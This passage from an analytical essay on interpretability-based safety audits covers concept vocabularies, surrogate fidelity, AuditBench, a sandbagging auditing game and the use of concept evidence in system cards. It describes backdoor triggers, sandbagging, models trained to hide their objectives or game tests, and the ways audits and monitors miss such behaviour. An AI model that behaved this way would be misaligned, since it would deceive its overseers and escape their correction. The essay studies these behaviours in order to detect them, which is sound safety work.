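Guide Labs used the model's own representations to calculate a coherence score for each concept. Most discovered concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while most named ones scored between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model also rated how crisp each concept was on a ten-point scale, and most concepts in both groups got 7 or 8. But the language model saw the label together with the tokens, so a fluent label could have made a loose group of tokens seem crisper. Guide Labs guarded against this problem with its human study of the Atlas names, but the post reports no such study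 of the discovered concepts.

Readers of the post can try matching five labels to five groups of tokens, but the task is easy when the labels are as different as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography". Telling British from Australian spelling would better test whether a label is precise.

Fifty clear examples are also weak evidence about the other 101,146 concepts. The post does not explain how Guide Labs chose them. If the company drew them at random and all 50 labels were right, up to about 6% of all the discovered concepts, or roughly 6,000, could still lack a good label, at 95% confidence. If the company looked for clear examples, it could have found 50 even if only one concept in 2,000 was clear.

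Another training run might also discover different concepts. Guide Labs criticises sparse autoencoders for finding different features when they start from different random values. Its own model, Steerling-8B, partly avoids this problem because each named concept has the same labels in every run. The discovered concepts have no labels, so a second run might divide the same information differently.

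### A missing word, a missing description or no stable meaning

Some features, such as Steerling-8B's concept for "you" in six languages, have no everyday name, but a short phrase describes them well. Other features may have no short description, as AlphaZero's plans seem not to. Still others may have no stable meaning because they depend on how one training run happened to divide up the activations. Most of the top-ranked GPT-2 features in Delisle and Tan's study had no match in a second autoencoder, so they may be of this third kind.

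A three-stage test could tell these cases apart. Researchers would first repeat the training from a new random start and look for a feature that is active on the same inputs and has the same effect on the output. They would then give people a one-sentence description of the feature and ask them to predict when it is active in new examples, including near misses. If they predicted poorly, people would study examples with feedback, as the grandmasters did, and try again.

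| What the feature lacks | Does it return after retraining? | Can people predict it from one sentence? | Can people predict it after studying examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| A short description | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stable meaning | No | Not needed | Not needed |

The last stage needs a control group that studies examples of an unrelated feature, so that improvement from general practice isn't mistaken for learning the concept. In the retraining stage, two runs can split the same few directions differently, so a feature may have no single match in the new run even though a small group of features there carries the same information. Researchers should therefore look for matching groups before concluding that a feature has no stable meaning.

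A feature might also reappear after every retraining, yet nobody who studies it manages to understand it. It could be beyond human understanding, or the lessons could have been too short or the students not expert enough. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions because they suspected that only such players could learn AlphaZero's concepts, and even the champions studied only four examples of each.

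## What does the unexplained part mean for a safety audit?

A safety auditor has no time to study every unnamed feature as closely as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's plans. The auditor usually wants a list of concepts to support the conclusion that the model has no dangerous goal and no trigger (an input that switches on harmful behavior). In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the most ambitious form of this plan "enumerative safety". It requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what the model computes, which no current method provides.

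### How a 99% score can miss every harmful decision

Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject invoices. Someone has tampered with its training so that it approves any invoice with a certain phrase in the notes, however suspicious the invoice is. An auditor collects 100,000 decisions and fits a surrogate that predicts them from concepts such as "known supplier" and "missing paperwork". The surrogate matches the model on 99% of the invoices. But the 1,000 it gets wrong include all 20 that contain the phrase, so its fidelity is 0% on the only harmful decisions.

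A surrogate tends to fail where the model uses something outside the vocabulary, such as a secret phrase, which nobody would list as a concept. The 1,000 misses could therefore include more harmful approvals than the average of 0.2 expected if the errors were random.

Raising the surrogate's average fidelity hardly helps. The surrogate could miss all 20 harmful approvals at any fidelity up to 99.98%, and the score would guarantee that it reproduces at least half of them only at 99.99% or above. The best surrogate in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison agreed with its image classifier on 99.7% of photographs, which in this audit would allow 300 disagreements.

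The opposite fault is harder to notice. Suppose the concept vector for "known supplier" also responds to the secret phrase. The surrogate then approves the same 20 invoices as the model, so the output residual on them is zero. But the explanation for each approval, that the company knows the supplier, is wrong because the concept's name doesn't cover the secret phrase.

| | Phrase missing from the vocabulary | Phrase hidden under "known supplier" |
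|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on all 100,000 decisions | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful approvals reproduced | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Harmful approvals among the 1,000 misses | 20 | 0 |
| Check that could reveal the fault | Reading the misses | Testing the name on unknown suppliers |

The auditor's sample might also not include any invoice with the phrase. The model would then behave normally on every invoice in the sample, and a vocabulary could score 100% on every existing measure. Completeness describes a model's behavior only on the inputs tested, and an auditor would not think to include a well-chosen trigger.

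### Finding a concept and finding none

Any model that can summarise a court report probably represents fraud in some way, so finding a concept for fraud inside a model is not by itself evidence that the model is fraudulent. The auditor needs to know when the concept is active and whether changing its value changes the model's decisions, and can test both by experiment.

A search for a particular goal may find nothing because the model doesn't have that goal. But the vocabulary may also lack the concept, the feature may have the wrong label, the test inputs may never have activated the feature, or the model may spread the information over hundreds of features that each look harmless alone.

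How much a search should change an auditor's mind depends on its hit rate, the chance that it finds a hidden trigger if there is one. Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind have a hidden trigger, and the search raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models.

| Hit rate of the search | Chance of a trigger if the search finds something | Chance of a trigger if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
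| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |

In the middle row, if 100 of 1,000 models have a trigger, the search finds 50 of them and raises 45 false alarms, so 50 of its 95 findings are real. Of the 905 models with no finding, 50 still have a trigger.

With a hit rate of 20%, a clean result barely lowers the original 10%, while a positive result triples it. Even a weak search is therefore worth running, mostly because it might find a fault. The completeness score cannot replace the hit rate, since the invoice model had a score of 99% and a hit rate of zero. Researchers need models with known faults to estimate the hit rate.

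### Audits of models with planted behavior

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging for auditing in general, but a team's success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

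*AuditBench*, which Marks co-wrote, replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the audit as often as needed. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behavior.

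The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools were black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most successful one raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which are white-box tools because they read activations, provided little benefit overall on any type of model.

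Autoencoder features made a large difference in one case, though. With a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent uncovered the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 using chat and autoencoder features. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from many, so luck may explain part of the improvement. Three other tools led to 14 or 15 successes on the same model.

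Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder found the right evidence, in features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent failed to use it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Completeness scores cannot measure this kind of failure, because the concept was in the vocabulary and had a reasonable name.

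The team also had to filter the autoencoder's output, which was too long and noisy for the agent. They kept only the places in a text where the active features shared a theme, assuming the rest was noise. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would also discard any sign of a hidden behavior that appears as an odd mixture of features.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor usually doesn't know which type a real model resembles, so the same clean report could belong near the middle or top row of the hit-rate table. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

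*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. This behavior, called sandbagging, could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. A second team, the auditors, had to say which models were sandbagging and which were not.

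The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. Probes for deception gave some correct warnings but also false alarms. When the auditors were allowed to train the models, they got two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers, and saw some promise but no strong evidence that the auditors would have won using them. We can't estimate a reliable error rate from only one team of auditors. The results do show that false alarms can be as serious a problem as missed faults, since an auditor learns nothing from a search that flags every clean model.

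### Harmful intent spread over many features

Planted behaviors test a whole audit. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower experiment, which tested whether a set of features contains one signal that a safety monitor would need, namely whether a user intends harm. They compared two kinds of detector for the language model Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe on all the activations at one layer, and the other could use only one or a few sparse autoencoder features.

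They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and the test included jailbreaks absent from training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked the model to capitalize it or find synonyms.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single feature did worse. Detectors with at least five features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but transferred less well to new ones. The team had expected the reverse, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

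The researchers also trained a probe on the rebuilt activations, and it generally did slightly worse than the probe on the original ones, so the reconstruction error contained a little useful information. Most of the useful information was probably in the features, but spread across so many that no small group held it all. That part would count as explained in a reconstruction score, yet an auditor reading the names of the active features could easily miss it.

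Marks objected that the experiment doesn't measure how complete the features are. He argued that even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into understandable parts, a detector limited to a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, replied that such a clear gap suggests the autoencoder had not found the right concepts, perhaps because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Marks's objection is convincing for the detectors with few features, but it does not affect the comparison between original and rebuilt activations. That comparison measures missing information directly, and the amount was small.

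Other experiments support this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on features with simpler methods and found no consistent advantage for the features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

The linear probe worked because the researchers had thousands of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. This limits its use in an audit, since nobody has labelled examples of a danger that nobody has imagined. An autoencoder finds features without labels, and here the features revealed an unexpected flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all commands. The team corrected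 this before comparing the detectors, and the correction also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar flaws without an autoencoder.

### Concept evidence in system cards and safety cases

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model, and a safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. Several of Anthropic's 2026 documents use evidence from inside the model, mainly to find and explain suspicious behavior.

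One method searches transcripts for unusually strong feature activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Investigators can use these flags to decide where to look, but they can't use them to estimate how often a model misbehaves, because a percentile threshold always flags something. The method also can't flag a transcript for a concept that has no feature.

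The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, reports a score based on such evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge rates the transcript from 1 to 10 for a particular mental state, such as treating the situation as a test. A rating of 6 or more means the tools linked that state to a concrete choice by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts were rated 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

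A rating of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts". But a state that the tools cannot read would also be absent from the readouts, and the scale has no rating for a mostly unreadable transcript. If the judge is right about the 43%, that figure is a minimum. The remaining 57% includes transcripts in which suspicion of a test did not affect the model's choices, and may include others in which it did but the tools missed it. Measuring how much of the activations the readouts covered would help separate the two. cheema's own complaint is that the card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior.

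Anthropic has also used a method that does not depend on a fixed vocabulary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

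This approach has a natural measure of the remainder, because whatever the second model cannot rebuild is missing from the description. But training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not truthful or readable text. Two models trained together could in principle use a phrase to carry information it doesn't convey to a human reader, much as "wing colour: 0.73" can carry information about a beak. So even a good reconstruction needs an outside check like the team's.

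The safety case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about misalignment that Anthropic knows about and misalignment it doesn't. It rates severe unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behavior as "very unlikely", based on four arguments from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. None of the four alone supports a rating stronger than "unlikely". The report also acknowledges that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

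These claims are about likelihood, not the share of behavior that named concepts explain. That is reasonable, since the invoice example shows that such a share would prove little. But combining several arguments works only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four arguments would wrongly clear a dangerous model 30% of the time, all four would do so together 0.8% of the time if their failures were independent, but the figure could stay at 30% if they shared a weakness.

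An earlier risk report from Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability work and exercises with deliberately trained models as evidence that a model could not undermine its own assessment. Concept evidence plays a supporting role in such arguments, and incidents can outweigh it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

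### Why auditors use incomplete vocabularies anyway

Major interpretability teams no longer treat a complete explanation as their immediate goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working directly on safety problems. In a companion post, the team argues that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim to decompose models fully into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behavior.

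The best argument for this change is that a concept researchers have found can be useful even if much else is missing, because they can confirm it by experiment. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues report preliminary work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When each question came with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the fall to a feature associated with refusals, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer.

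Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This result doesn't depend on explaining anything else in Haiku. The same experiment would be useful for the invoice model. An auditor who suspected the phrase could delete it from the notes and confirm the suspicion within minutes if approvals turned into rejections.

Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability is much more valuable than the vague and approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the approximate kind should already help. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks more of the value comes from checking known concerns when no data can isolate them. For example, if a model and its user nearly always agree, it is hard to collect data that shows whether the model reports its own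 beliefs or the user's.

Other evidence can partly make up for what the concepts leave unexplained. In the sandbagging game, a small amount of training on the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, without anyone identifying a concept for underperformance. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. In *AuditBench*, the best tools didn't need access to activations.

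Lindsey gives a reason not to rely on that advantage. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less than before. Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model reasons without writing it out and uses concepts missing from the auditor's vocabulary, both kinds of evidence can fail on the same decision. The case for using partial vocabularies is therefore strong when investigating a known problem but much weaker when declaring a model free of problems.

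### Auditing what the concepts miss

An auditor can begin by scoring the important decisions separately, which shows failures more clearly than giving those decisions more weight in one overall score. The invoice surrogate missed every harmful approval, so its separate score on them is 0 of 20. If each harmful approval instead counted 1,000 times as much as any other decision, the surrogate's overall score would fall from 99% to 83%, which still looks respectable.

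In a real audit, auditors don't know in advance which decisions are harmful, but they can choose categories where an error would be serious, such as payments above a certain amount or requests about dangerous chemicals, and report the score for the worst category alongside the average. In ELUDE, for instance, seven scene groups scored zero, which the average didn't show. Scores for small categories are less certain. Even if a surrogate reproduces all 20 decisions sampled from one category, its true miss rate there could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

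Auditors can only score the categories they think of, so they should also read the decisions that the surrogate gets wrong. In the invoice audit, these misses contain harmful approvals at 100 times the normal rate. Reading 100 of the 1,000 misses would give an auditor an 88% chance of seeing at least one harmful approval, compared with 2% for 100 random invoices. Auditors can similarly rank a language model's outputs by reconstruction error or by the influence of error nodes. The disguised request for malicious software, which filled Haiku's attribution graph with error nodes, would have ranked near the top.

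Large errors often have harmless causes, such as rare languages or broken formatting, so the next step is to look for structure in the activation residual. Researchers can group inputs whose residuals point in similar directions, or train a second autoencoder on the residual, as Engels and colleagues did. To check for a known danger, they can repeat Google DeepMind's comparison by training the same kind of probe on the original activations, the reconstructed activations and the residual alone. If a probe can detect harmful intent from the residual alone, the vocabulary is missing something relevant to safety, even if the residual makes up only a small share of the variance.

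An auditor can also delete the residual and record which decisions change. If 300 of 100,000 invoices get a different answer, those 300 deserve attention even if the average loss is tiny. Some decisions may change only because the deletion produces activations unfamiliar to the model, so it helps to compare the changes with those from deleting a random part of the same size.

None of these searches would reveal the phrase hidden under "known supplier", because the surrogate gets those invoices right and the residual contains nothing unusual. The auditor would have to test whether the concept matches its name, by trying invoices with unknown suppliers and strange notes and checking whether the concept's value is high when it shouldn't be.

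Blind tests can check the whole procedure, including the names and the auditor's judgement. One team plants behaviors in some copies of a model and leaves others clean, and a second team audits all the copies without knowing which are which. The clean copies should have harmless oddities, because such oddities readily attracted suspicion in the sandbagging game. The planted behaviors should also vary in subtlety. A test reported in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 found that auditing before release can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company, but such a model is among the easiest to catch.

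Even if auditors found all 14 planted behaviors, their true miss rate for similar behaviors could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, they would need to find 59 out of 59. Both figures assume that the planted behaviors resemble the really dangerous ones, which more tests can't guarantee.

Training can make an earlier test result obsolete. *The Story So Far* explains in general terms that if developers train a model against a readout of a concept, the information may move to where the readout no longer detects it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats this kind of contamination as a separate risk to assess. Auditors therefore need at least one readout that developers did not use in training, and they need to repeat the blind tests whenever training changes.
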